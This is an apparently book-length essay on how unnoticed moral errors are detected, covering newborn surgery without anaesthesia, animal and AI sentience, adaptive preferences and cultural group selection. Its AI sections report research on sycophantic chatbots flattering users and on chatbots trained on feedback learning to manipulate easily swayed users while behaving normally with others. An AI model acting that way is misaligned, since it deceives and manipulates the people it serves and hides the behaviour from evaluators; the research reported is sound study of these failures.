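Well into the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic. The babies couldn't describe what they felt, and many couldn't cry because the anaesthetist had paralysed them to keep them still, but doctors eventually found the error.

### Surgery on newborns

In 1985 a premature baby called Jeffrey Lawson had a heart operation at the children's hospital in Washington, DC. He died about a month later. According to the American Veterinary Medical Association's *Evolution of pain management in children holds parallels for animals* (2001), his mother, Jill, discovered from his medical records that he had been conscious throughout the operation, paralysed by a drug similar to curare. A doctor had assured her that he would have an anaesthetic. Oxford University Press' *Why is pain in children ignored?* (2013) recounts that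 she wrote dozens of letters asking for a review of the policy and received many condescending rebuffs. In 1986 the Washington Post published her story, and other parents came forward with theirs.

Many doctors believed that newborns felt little or no pain. *Pain and Its Effects in the Human Neonate and Fetus* (Anand and Hickey, 1988) lists their reasons. Early studies had concluded that a newborn's reactions to injury did not involve the cortex, the outer layer of the brain. Newborns' nerves also lack much of the myelin, the fatty coating that speeds up signals. Anand and Hickey replied that adults' pain signals also travel along nerve fibres with little or no myelin, and that a baby's slower signals have a shorter distance to cover.

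Other doctors feared the drugs, with some reason. *The use of opioids in neonates* (1987) reviewed 933 newborns admitted to surgical intensive care at Great Ormond Street, a London children's hospital, between 1980 and 1984. Only 14 percent received opioids after surgery, and four babies at first failed to come off their ventilators because the opioids had slowed their breathing.

Sources disagree about how many babies went without anaesthesia. *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia* (Yuki, Matsunami and colleagues, 2017) cites a report that 77 percent of newborns having one common heart operation received only a muscle relaxant, or a relaxant and nitrous oxide (laughing gas), a weak anaesthetic. But in a 1991 letter printed in the Los Angeles Times under the title *Search for Relief From Pain*, the assistant director of a Californian infant care unit called the claim that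 almost all premature babies had gone without anaesthesia "totally baseless".

Doctors also argued that babies wouldn't remember the pain. Later research made this factual claim doubtful. Harvard Medical School's *The Long Life of Early Pain* describes studies in which boys circumcised without pain relief reacted more strongly to injections up to six months later. But the argument also assumes that pain matters less if the patient forgets it, and no study of babies could show whether that is true. Few adults would agree to an operation without anaesthetic, even if a drug would erase the memory afterwards.

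### The trials

For his doctoral thesis, *Metabolic and endocrine effects of surgery and anaesthesia in the human newborn* (1985), K. J. S. Anand, a doctor at Oxford, took blood samples from 29 newborns before surgery and for a day afterwards. Their stress responses were briefer than those of adults but larger.

He then ran randomised trials. The best known is *Randomised trial of fentanyl anaesthesia in preterm babies undergoing surgery*, which he published in the Lancet in 1987 with Wolfgang Sippell and Albert Aynsley-Green. Sixteen premature babies needed an operation to close a blood vessel near the heart. All received nitrous oxide and a paralysing drug, and eight also received fentanyl, a strong opioid. The eight without fentanyl had significantly larger rises in adrenaline, blood sugar and several other measures of stress. Two and three days later their urine showed more signs of muscle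 breakdown, and they had more problems with circulation and metabolism.

In another trial, reported in *Does halothane anaesthesia decrease the metabolic and endocrine stress responses*, Anand, Sippell and colleagues (1988) randomised 36 newborns to receive halothane, an anaesthetic gas, or to go without it. Yuki and colleagues report that the babies who went without it had more complications, including stomach bleeding and irregular heartbeats.

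These trials were small. A later one compared deep with lighter anaesthesia in 45 newborns having heart surgery. Four of the 15 babies given lighter anaesthesia died, and none of the 30 given deep anaesthesia did. If the depth made no difference, the chance of all four deaths falling in the smaller group would be

(15 × 14 × 13 × 12) / (45 × 44 × 43 × 42) ≈ 0.009

or just under 1 percent.

Blood samples, complications and a comparison group revealed a failure that babies could not report. Even a doctor who was sure that babies felt nothing didn't want them to bleed or die, so the results counted as a failure by his own standards. Anand and Hickey wrote that the body's response to injury was important in newborns "regardless of any philosophical view on consciousness".

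This made the error easier to correct, but it left the question of pain partly open. A 2005 review of fetal pain by researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, concluded that stress hormones and withdrawal reflexes don't prove that a fetus feels pain, because both can occur without conscious processing (UCSF, 2008). The evidence that newborns feel pain is stronger. Local anaesthetic prevented the rise in heart rate and blood pressure during circumcision, and trained listeners could tell cries of pain from cries of hunger. But if untreated pain had done babies no medical harm, doctors who doubted that babies felt pain would have had much less reason to change their practice.

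People also had to listen to Kanwaljeet Anand's research, and his peers' first response was lukewarm, according to Bernard Becker Medical Library's *Kanwaljeet S. Anand Oral History* (2019). Newspapers then accused doctors of disgraceful conduct and later printed apologies. The Los Angeles Times' *Painkillers Recommended for Surgery on Premature Babies* reported that in September 1987 the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended general anaesthesia for babies wherever possible. The research and Jill Lawson's story reached the public at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

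Some people had known all along that newborns felt pain. Anne Fletcher, a doctor in Washington, responded to the claim that people had generally assumed they felt little by asking, "Assumed by whom?" The Los Angeles Times' *Researchers Study Babies' Sensitivity to Pain* (1987) quotes her as saying that those at the bedside saw babies flinch.

### Animals

Farmed animals can flinch and cry out too, and unlike a paralysed newborn, they can walk away. Farmers slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens. Alison Mood and colleagues estimated that fish farms killed between 78 and 171 billion fish in 2019, and the research group Rethink Priorities put the number of farmed shrimp killed in 2020 at about 440 billion.

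In a preference test, researchers offer an animal a choice and see what it takes, sometimes making it work for an option. Georgia Mason and colleagues (2001) let fur-farmed mink push weighted doors to reach extra nests, toys, a pool of water and other things. The mink worked hardest for the pool. When the researchers shut them out of it for a day, the mink's stress hormones rose about as much as when they went without food. In a 2000 experiment, lame chickens ate more of a feed containing a painkiller than chickens that walked normally did, and the lamer they were, the more of the drug they took.

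In species less like us, researchers look for several markers of sentience, the capacity for feelings such as pain. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, led a 2021 review for the British government that used eight markers, including whether an animal has receptors for damage, whether painkillers change its response to injury, and whether it weighs avoiding harm against getting something it wants. The reviewers were confident that octopuses met seven of the eight and true crabs five. Parliament then included both groups in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022.

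A crab that fails three tests for pain may not feel pain, or researchers may not have run the right test. The tests also rely on an analogy with humans, the only animals that can say they are in pain. Critics of research on fish pain, such as the neuroscientist Brian Key, argue that fish lack the brain structures that pain requires. Defenders answer that a different structure might do the same job, just as birds use different brain structures for many abilities that depend on the cortex in mammals. More experiments can narrow this dispute but may not settle it.

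The newborns had another advantage over animals. Their doctors wanted them to live and be well, so complications were bad news to the people in charge. A farmer, by contrast, wants eggs or meat. Breeders have produced chickens that grow so fast that many go lame, and such a flock can still be profitable. In the earlier arithmetic, preference tests and markers help to estimate the u's, how well or badly life goes for each animal, but not the w's, the weight each animal's welfare is given. A farmer who gives a chicken's pain almost no weight can accept every result and go on as before.

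### People who do not exist yet

Future people can't yet show pain, preferences or injuries. If we leave them a poisoned aquifer, the harm will become observable only after everyone who could have prevented it is dead. The people who notice it may be able to avoid repeating the mistake.

Even their belated complaint faces what Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. A country, for example, could use up its good soil or conserve it. Using it up makes life easier for a century and harder afterwards. The policy also affects where people live and work, and so whom they marry and when they have children. If your parents had conceived a child a few months later, that child would have been somebody else. After two centuries, nobody alive under one policy would have existed under the other.

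Suppose people born after their ancestors deplete the soil have lives worth 40 each, on a scale where anything above zero is worth living, and people born after conservation would have had lives worth 80. A woman born after depletion complains that her ancestors ruined her soil. They could have answered that she would never have existed if they had conserved it, and that she is glad to be alive. If an act can wrong someone only by making her worse off than she would have been, they did not wrong her.

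Most people still think depletion was wrong. Parfit responded by comparing the outcomes rather than how particular people fare in them. On his view, if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. Other philosophers say that people can have rights against their ancestors even if they would not exist had those rights been respected. Either answer could make depletion wrong, but neither follows from anything the woman could report about her life, so even an accurate description of the dust on her fields would not show that anyone wronged her.

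### Systems trained to talk

AI systems might one day be moral patients, beings whose interests matter morally for their own sake, and some philosophers think a few could be already. Unlike a newborn, a language model can produce an eloquent complaint on request, whether or not it feels anything, because it has learned to continue text written by people who have feelings and talk about them. Its developers can also train it to be more likely to claim feelings, deny them or express uncertainty.

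Samuel Cartwright wrongly blamed a disease he had invented for enslaved people running away. Training, unlike that disease, really can produce behavior that looks like a protest but isn't caused by suffering. If training would lead a model to make the same complaint whether or not it felt anything, the complaint is not evidence either way about whether it does.

In May 2025, Anthropic, an AI company, published a welfare assessment of its model Claude Opus 4. In a preference test, the model tended to avoid harmful tasks when it had a choice. Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies AI welfare, also interviewed the model and found that its answers about consciousness depended heavily on how the interviewer framed the question. In Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, the model gave a 15 to 20 percent probability that it was conscious under a variety of prompts. These answers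 were more consistent, but training can also produce consistency. Kyle Fish, who works on model welfare at Anthropic, had publicly estimated in 2025 that a current model had about a 15 percent chance of being conscious, and a model trained on such discussions could repeat their estimates.

Introspection studies are more informative because the researchers know the right answer. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic (2025) first recorded the pattern of activity inside a model associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters. He then added that pattern while the model was doing something unrelated and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in only about 20 percent of trials, but it almost never claimed to notice one when he had injected nothing. So some of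 its reports do depend on its internal state.

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with large open models in *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*. The models could often detect that something unusual had happened but could not identify it, and they tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple".

Other reports are wrong. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model to explain its method, it reproduced the explanation people give, which is to add the digits and carry the one.

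Cameron Berg and colleagues (2025) prompted a model to attend to its own processing, then asked it about experience. When they suppressed internal features linked to deception and role-play, the model claimed to have experiences in 96 percent of trials. When they amplified those features, the figure fell to 16 percent. The model may be pretending when it denies having experiences. Or suppressing the features may have weakened the training that teaches models to deny experience, so that the model fell back on patterns from the human text it was trained on. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

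The evidence as a whole supports trusting a model's statements about itself only where someone can check them. Nobody can yet check whether a model feels anything, which is the question that matters most for its welfare. Behavioural markers of sentience help less with models than with crabs, because a crab that guards an injured claw did not learn to do so from people. A system trained on human behaviour can show these markers whether or not it is sentient, which Birch calls the gaming problem.

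### The silent hemisphere

At least some people already worry about each of these possible victims. Williams describes one that people overlook, a subordinate consciousness that might exist in one half of every human brain. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Are we in the midst of an ongoing moral catastrophe?* (2019) retells the idea with the left half in control and the right half unable to express itself.

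The idea comes from patients whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, usually to treat epilepsy. In a 1970s experiment, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient's left hemisphere a chicken's foot and his right hemisphere a snowy scene. His left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, picked out a picture of a shovel. When they asked why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere, which produced the answer, had not seen the snow, and it gave a confident but false explanation for the right hemisphere's choice.

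Suppose that the right hemisphere of an ordinary person is separately conscious and miserable. It couldn't complain, because in most people the left hemisphere controls speech. If the left also controlled the body, the right couldn't flinch or run away. A blood test wouldn't help because the two share a bloodstream, and a preference test would record the choices of whichever hemisphere controlled behavior. If we asked the person whether there was a second mind in their head, the left hemisphere would sincerely answer no. Anand could compare babies who had fentanyl with babies who hadn't, but everyone would have this arrangement from birth, so there would be no unaffected group for comparison.

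Surgeons have removed the left hemisphere from a few patients, who lost most of their speech but remained conscious, which suggests that the right hemisphere can support a mind alone. But these cases don't show that it does so while the left is still there, and many neuroscientists think an intact corpus callosum joins the two into one mind. Williams thinks that if there were such a victim, our failure to notice might only partly excuse us, because the evidence has been available for decades.

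### Advocates

When victims can't speak, other people have to speak for them, and the victims can't correct their misunderstandings. Jill Lawson was right about what her son had needed. But the doctors who withheld anaesthetics for fear of stopping a baby's breathing also thought they were protecting babies. Lawson and the doctors could both claim to speak for the patient, and it took trials to show who was right.

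In 1965 a British committee under the zoologist Roger Brambell examined the welfare of farmed animals. It thought fine hexagonal wire was a bad floor for hens' cages and recommended a heavier rectangular mesh. A few years later Barry Hughes and Arthur Black let hens choose between floors, and the hens preferred the fine wire. The committee had meant well and had reasonably imagined how thin wire would feel to stand on, but hens' feet are different from ours. The error came to light only because researchers had a way to test the hens' preference and thought to use it.

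Advocates can be wrong even about people who have a language. In 1880 an international congress in Milan voted to teach deaf children by speech and to exclude sign language. Nearly all the delegates could hear. They believed that speech would bring deaf people into ordinary society, and schools in many countries punished children for signing. Correction was very slow even though deaf people could object, and did so for the next century. The congress's successor formally expressed regret only in 2010.

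Future people cannot tell us whether we have judged their interests correctly. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, and the first, Sophie Howe, opposed a new stretch of motorway near Newport that would have cost more than a billion pounds. The Welsh government cancelled it in 2019. Howe may have spared later generations some pollution and debt, or she may have left them with a poorer economy. They will never be able to compare life with and without the road, and according to the non-identity argument, most people in the distant future would not have existed if it had been built.

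Advocates also choose whom to speak for. People kill about five times as many shrimp as farmed land animals each year, but shrimp attract far less public concern than pigs or dogs. Other advocates extend a cause further than the evidence supports. Anand told reporters in 1987 that he would be very upset if opponents of abortion used his findings, because the nerve pathways in an early fetus had not developed. The people who ignored his warning believed, as he did, that they were representing somebody who couldn't speak.

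An advocate for an AI system may not even know what would help it. In August 2025 Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users, partly in case the models had welfare. Ending such a conversation could be a relief to a model that suffers during it, but if each conversation is closer to a separate life, as some philosophers have suggested, ending it could be more like a death. The model's stated preference would come from the same training as the rest of its output.

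## Contentment that hides a wrong

A newborn or a hen can't tell anyone that something is wrong. Some people could complain but say they are fine when asked, because they have stopped wanting what they lack or never thought anyone owed it to them.

### Elster's fox

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster named *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable and called a desire like the fox's an adaptive preference, meaning one that has adjusted to what is available. He was criticizing the utilitarian idea that a good society satisfies people's wants. By that measure, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, since he doesn't want them. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion is a poor reason for keeping them from him.

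A Stoic or a Buddhist may also come to want less, but she does so on purpose, to fit her desires to the world. Elster called this character planning and did not object to it. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that the fox's change of mind about the grapes, by contrast, is unconscious and relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach.

Elster thought adaptive preferences and deliberate character planning usually look different from outside. The fox disparages what he can't have, while the planner learns to value what she has. An adaptive preference also tends to reverse when the options change. Elster added a test that can rule out this kind of adaptation. If someone wants to do something and is free to do it or not, a lack of options can't explain why she wants it. A woman who wants to stay at home although she could easily take a job passes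 this test. If no job is open to her, the test is inconclusive, because she might have preferred to stay at home anyway.

### A survey near Calcutta

In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987), the economist Amartya Sen argues that severe inequalities often last because the people who lose by them come to accept them as legitimate. Some of these people may never have hoped for anything better. Someone with no prospect of change has good reason to enjoy small mercies and want only what seems possible, since this spares her disappointment. But her deprivation then hardly shows up in any measure of happiness or satisfied desire.

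Sen's best-known evidence comes from a survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 45.6 percent of widowers rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5 percent of widows, and no widow chose "indifferent". Yet widows in India tended to have worse food and medical care than widowers.

*General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (Lal and Seal, 1949) seems to be the source of the survey. It covers one area in an exceptional year, and the percentages are based on what people said, not on what a doctor found. The two groups may also have differed in other ways. Widowers could remarry and many widows could not, so healthy men may have left the widowers' group by finding new wives. The famine may have killed the sickest widows. Some widows may also have felt ill and kept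 it from an official.

Later evidence is mixed. Sen pointed out in 2002 that people in Kerala, who live longer than other Indians, report more illness than people in Bihar, who die much younger. But S. V. Subramanian and colleagues (2009) found that poorer and less educated Indians generally reported worse health than others, as we would expect if their reports were accurate. A 2004 national survey found about 13 percent more illness among older widows than among older widowers. Indian widows still face particular disadvantages, which James, Sadhu and Bloom (2025), in *Widowhood, gender and disadvantage in India*, expect to grow. Deprivation evidently doesn't always stop people from reporting that they are ill.

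Sen also had evidence that didn't depend on women's opinions of their own health. Women tend to outlive men when both get similar food and care. In the 1980s there were about 102 women for every 100 men in Africa, but only 93 in India. With Africa's ratio, India would have had about 30 million more women. A census can detect that gap even if all the missing women would have said they were healthy.

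### How people come not to complain

Contentment of this kind can have at least three causes, and a single person may be subject to all of them.

People may not object to a wrong because they expect too little. Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* describes Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln in India. The kiln paid women less than men for heavier work and never promoted them, but she didn't protest, because she took it for granted that nothing would change. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met women who had been severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They had not thought of themselves as malnourished, or of their surroundings as unhealthy, until a government programme taught them otherwise. They then began asking the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. The programme left these women better off but less content, so an official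 who judged it by a contentment survey might have cancelled it.

Other people know they are suffering but lack the concept they would need to recognize it as a wrong. Nussbaum's example is Vasanti, who stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She thought the beatings were painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot, and it didn't occur to her that he was violating her rights.

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes a related problem, hermeneutical injustice, which occurs when people can't make sense of an important part of their experience because people like them have had little say in forming the concepts that everyone uses. One of her cases is Carmita Wood, who worked at Cornell University in the 1970s. A professor kept groping her and pressing against her, and the strain made her ill, so she left. When she applied for unemployment benefit,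 she had no name for what had driven her out, so she put down personal reasons, and the claim failed. In 1975 she and other women compared their experiences and settled on the term "sexual harassment".

Fricker's critics say she makes victims sound more confused than they usually are. Rebecca Mason argued in 2011 that marginalised people often understand perfectly well what is happening to them, and that everyone else lacks the concept. The difference matters for detecting errors, because if Wood didn't understand her own experience, she needed a new idea, but if she did, she needed other people to adopt hers.

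The people who benefit from a wrong may deliberately shape what others want. John Stuart Mill argued in *The Subjection of Women* (1869) that men wanted willing wives rather than forced ones, and had used the whole of women's education to make them willing. The sociologist Steven Lukes later argued that power is most effective when it shapes people's desires so that they never object.

Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in 1838, described in his 1845 autobiography how slaveholders gave the people they enslaved a holiday between Christmas and New Year. The slaveholders encouraged them to spend it drunk, and even bet on who could drink the most whisky. Douglass thought the aim was to make them sick of freedom, so that they would go back to the fields almost with relief. The method did not always work, since Douglass saw its purpose despite having been through it himself.

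Jayamma might have started to object if she had heard of a kiln that promoted women, and Vasanti if someone had told her about her rights. Such information is harder to spread where someone profits from people's contentment, because that person will try to suppress it.

### System justification

Psychologists have tried to measure how far people defend arrangements that harm them. In 1994, John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed that people want to see their society as fair even when it treats them badly, which they called system justification. Seeing society as fair would be comforting, since it is easier to live under rules we think we deserve.

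The theory predicts that the worst-off will sometimes defend the system more than anyone else, because they have the most discomfort to relieve. Jost and colleagues reported some support for this in 2003. In one American survey, for example, people on low incomes were more likely than richer people to say that large differences in pay are needed to make people work hard.

A larger test did not support that prediction. Mark Brandt (2013) used surveys of more than 150,000 people in the United States and dozens of other countries to compare how much advantaged and disadvantaged groups trusted government and other institutions. Disadvantaged people did not consistently trust these institutions more, and in some comparisons trusted them less.

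Jost has replied that the theory doesn't depend on this prediction. He argues that most people have some motive to defend the system, but that it outweighs their own interests and those of their group only in certain conditions. That is plausible, though it makes the theory harder to refute. Chuma Owuamalam, Mark Rubin and Russell Spears think the motive may not be needed to explain this support. Members of a poor group might support the system because they hope to rise within it, which is an ordinary kind of self-interest.

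There is better evidence that believing in the system feels good. In a study of 18 countries published in 2018, Salvador Vargas-Salfate and colleagues found that people who thought their society was fair tended to be more satisfied with their lives and less anxious and depressed later. The link was modest, but if it is causal, satisfaction surveys partly measure how good people's situation is and partly whether they have accepted it.

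### Who may overrule the contented

If contentment can be a symptom of injustice, anyone who dislikes how other people live can claim that those people are content only because they have adapted to their circumstances. *Amartya Sen as Paternalist*, published by the IEA, a free-market think tank in London, defends the traditional liberal view that people's choices are a reasonable guide to what they value. On that view, experts could use Sen's theory to justify replacing those choices with their own.

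The history of expert opinion supports this objection. In a 1999 study by Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger, 54 percent of the Americans with serious disabilities they interviewed said that their quality of life was good or excellent, though many people assume that a serious disability makes life miserable. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has argued against dismissing such answers as adaptive preferences, because doing so assumes that disability is bad, which the answers give us reason to doubt. Experts who use a theory of adaptive preferences this way could miss their own error, because they would discount the testimony that would have corrected it.

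Nussbaum takes the objection seriously. She rejects both the view that every existing preference counts equally and the view that preferences don't matter, and she has three main replies:

- Refusing to criticise preferences isn't neutral. Intimidation and custom can affect even people's desire for basic liberties, so a government that follows existing preferences may be following whoever did the intimidating.
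- Governments should guarantee people the ability to do things, without requiring that they do them. Jayamma should have a real chance of promotion, and she can turn it down.
- We can ask people afterwards. The women in Andhra Pradesh were happy with the changes and wouldn't have chosen to go back.

The last reply works as a test because someone who has lived both ways can compare them. The test is easy to apply to clean water. But a cult member may be just as sure that she wouldn't go back to her old life, and Carlsmith's altruist, who becomes an egoist after reading a novel, would be glad to have read it. The test also comes too late for anyone deciding whether to start a programme.

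Serene Khader offers a more cautious approach in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She doesn't assume that people with adaptive preferences have lost the ability to think for themselves. On her account, we should suspect a preference when it has these features:

1. It is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, such as being adequately fed.
2. She formed it in conditions that were bad for her flourishing.
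3. She would probably change it if she examined it and had better conditions.

This only gives outsiders a reason to start a conversation. Khader thinks they should then find out why the person chooses as she does, because what looks like a low opinion of herself is often a trade-off. A woman who eats last and least may believe she deserves less food than her husband. Or she may know that she needs as much as he does, but also that she would lose the family's support if she insisted on it. To tell which, Khader suggests asking whether she would take both the food and the support if she could. If she would, she never endorsed her hunger, and the choice she faces should change.

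If she would still refuse the food, we have to decide whether this is adaptation or a conviction such as a religious fast. Khader's first condition depends on a view of what flourishing is, just as Nussbaum's guarantees depend on a view of which abilities matter most. Both try to keep these views broad enough for people in many cultures to accept. Their tests are good at exposing mistakes about what somebody wants, but they can't expose a mistake in the idea of flourishing they rely on.

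### Flattery by AI systems

Developers train AI chatbots partly on people's ratings, so a chatbot can learn to tell users what they like to hear, a tendency called sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 11 models, including GPT-4o and older versions of Claude and Gemini. The models approved of users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 Reddit posts in which people described a quarrel and asked who was to blame. Readers had voted that every writer was in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases.

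The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those whose chatbot endorsed their actions rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about 10 percent less willing to apologise or put things right. They also rated the answers 9 percent better and were 13 percent more willing to use the chatbot again.

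The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which people read about invented quarrels and imagined being the person at fault. Readers trusted the advice less when they knew it came from an AI system than when they believed a person had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

The study had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because the researchers found that people often took neutral answers as approval. So we can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from the other version's criticism. In the live chats, nobody had established who was to blame, so some people may have been right not to apologise. The study recorded what people intended to do rather than what they did, and all the participants were in the United States.

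*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked at ordinary use instead. Its four researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, had an AI model classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare. The most common severe type, in which Claude might seriously distort a user's picture of reality, made up 0.076 percent of conversations. But about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind. In a typical example involving value judgements, someone asks repeatedly whether a partner is manipulative or whether they themselves did wrong, and accepts each verdict with little argument.

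In that week's conversations, the researchers found signs that some users had actually adopted false beliefs (0.048 percent) or taken actions they regretted (0.018 percent). They found no confirmed case of Claude distorting a user's values. This isn't very reassuring, because they could recognise such a case only if the user noticed it and mentioned it in the same conversation, and a person whose values have shifted may see nothing wrong.

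The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with at least a moderate risk of distortion were more likely than average to get a thumbs up. Positive ratings were much less common than average when users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. But they were more common than average when users had apparently come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

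A developer who trains on such ratings may therefore reward the wrong thing, though this doesn't always happen. Developers train chatbots with preference models, which predict what answers people will like. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 invented conversations and found that selecting the answers it scored highest did not much change how common distorting answers were. Training directly on user feedback can have worse results. In a 2025 paper, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots to please simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of the users were easy to manipulate, the chatbots learned to manipulate those users and behave normally with the rest.

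OpenAI made a mistake of this kind in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. Its own evaluations had looked good, and people who tried the update before release had seemed to like it. Users exposed the problem by posting examples of the model praising obviously terrible ideas, which they might not have done if the flattery had been subtler.

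People can rate an adviser more highly when it makes more moral errors. Suppose 100 people each ask about a quarrel, and 40 of them are in the wrong. They rate an adviser 6 out of 7 if it says they were right and 5 if it says they were wrong. An adviser that correctly tells each person whether they were right averages (60 × 6 + 40 × 5) / 100 = 5.6. One that tells everybody they were right averages 6.0. A developer who compares only these averages will choose the second adviser, which leaves 40 people with a false belief about what they owe someone.

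The gap could widen over time, because people who get used to approval may rate honest criticism even lower. Asking users again a year later would identify those who had come to regret sending an angry message, but not those who still thought they were right to send it. The recipient might disagree, but only the user gives a rating.

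## Competition between societies as a slow test of norms

When everyone in a society accepts a bad norm, nobody inside it will complain. But if the norm leaves the society poorer, weaker or less populous than its neighbours, both may disappear. This could threaten the premise that, luck aside, people correct only errors that produce a failure signal. How far it does depends on how often this happens, how long it takes and which norms it removes.

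### How a norm spreads from group to group

Researchers call the process cultural group selection. Darwin suggested in *The Descent of Man* that a tribe whose members were always ready to help each other would defeat most other tribes. The modern theory applies the same thought to customs, which people learn, rather than to inherited traits. Groups need to have different norms, and children and newcomers need to learn the norms of the group they live in, so that the differences last. If the differences also affect how groups fare, a norm can spread in several ways:

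- Groups that have it grow, split into new groups or conquer others.
- People in struggling groups copy it from successful ones.
- People move to groups where they expect to live better, and adopt the norms they find there.

Suppose that some fraction of groups has a norm, and that the odds of finding it in a group (groups with it divided by groups without it) are multiplied by 1 + s in each generation. Here s is the norm's advantage. If s is 0.05, then for every 100 successors that the other groups leave, an equal number of groups with the norm leave 105. For the norm to rise from 10 percent of groups (odds of 1 to 9) to 90 percent (odds of 9 to 1), the odds have to grow 81-fold, which takes

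t = ln 81 / ln 1.05 ≈ 90 generations

or about 2,250 years at 25 years per generation.

| Advantage per generation (s) | Generations from 10% to 90% | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 442 | 11,000 |
| 0.05 | 90 | 2,250 |
| 0.20 | 24 | 600 |
| 0.50 | 11 | 270 |

Most new norms start out much rarer than this. With s at 0.05, a norm that begins in one group in a thousand needs about 187 generations to reach 90 percent, or more than 4,600 years.

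Norms can spread much faster by imitation than by conquest, because nobody has to die or move. In *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population*, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled mathematically how people imitate each other across groups, and found that norms that benefit a group can spread rapidly under plausible conditions. But people have to be able to see what they are copying, and it is much harder to see how a foreign system of courts or marriage fits together than to see how a neighbour's plough works. One family also can't try out such a system on its own.

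### Clan warfare in New Guinea

In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) used anthropologists' records of warfare in New Guinea to estimate how fast groups replace each other. Peter Turchin gives their main figures in *The New Guinea Puzzle*. Among the Mae Enga, a highland people, 18 percent of clans went extinct in each 25-year generation. Typically a clan lost a war to a neighbour, and most of its members scattered and joined clans where they had relatives. Across the peoples in the study, the extinction rate ranged from 1.6 to 31.3 percent, with a median of 16.7.

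From rates like these, Soltis and colleagues estimated that a useful norm would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most groups. The simple model gives a similar answer. If clans without the norm disappear at the median rate and clans with it never do, the odds that a clan has the norm grow by a factor of 1/0.833, or 1.2, each generation, and the norm spreads from 10 to 90 percent of clans in about 600 years. If the norm only halves a clan's risk, this takes about 1,150 years. Real norms would usually spread more slowly, since clans also lose wars because they have fewer men or unreliable allies.

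These figures show that clans disappeared fast enough for selection to work, but not that it favoured any particular norm. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003) acknowledge that the New Guinea cases reveal little about which customs selection might have favoured. They consider the Nuer and the Dinka, cattle-keeping peoples of southern Sudan, more informative. The Nuer's customs about bridewealth, the cattle a groom's family gives to the bride's, helped them maintain larger tribes and so bring more men to a fight. In the nineteenth century they expanded rapidly at the Dinka's expense, absorbing many of the people they defeated. The Nuer won because they had more fighters, which is no reason to think their view of marriage was fairer.

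Turchin points out that New Guinea has more than a thousand languages, so whole peoples must have died out very rarely, even while their clans were destroying each other. Most of the fighting was between clans that spoke the same language and presumably shared most of their norms. If every Mae Enga clan had been wrong in the same way about what men owe women, clan wars could have gone on forever without correcting the error. For much of history, competition between large societies could likewise do little to eliminate slavery, because so many of them practised it.

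### How long communes lasted

Nineteenth-century Americans founded hundreds of communes. Many had written rules, which makes it easier to see which norms were associated with survival. In 2000 the anthropologist Richard Sosis compared 200 of these communes and found that 39 percent of the religious ones still existed twenty years after their founding, compared with 6 percent of the secular ones.

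One explanation is that religious communes demanded more of their members. In *My Spiritual Journey Part 5*, the evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson gives the example of a group with a painful initiation. Nobody would go through it without intending to stay, so it keeps out people who would take the food and avoid the work. *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) tested this idea by collecting the rules that 83 communes imposed, such as bans on alcohol or on contact with outsiders. Religious communes with more of these rules lasted longer. Among secular communes, extra rules made no clear difference, so demanding more of members can't be the whole explanation.

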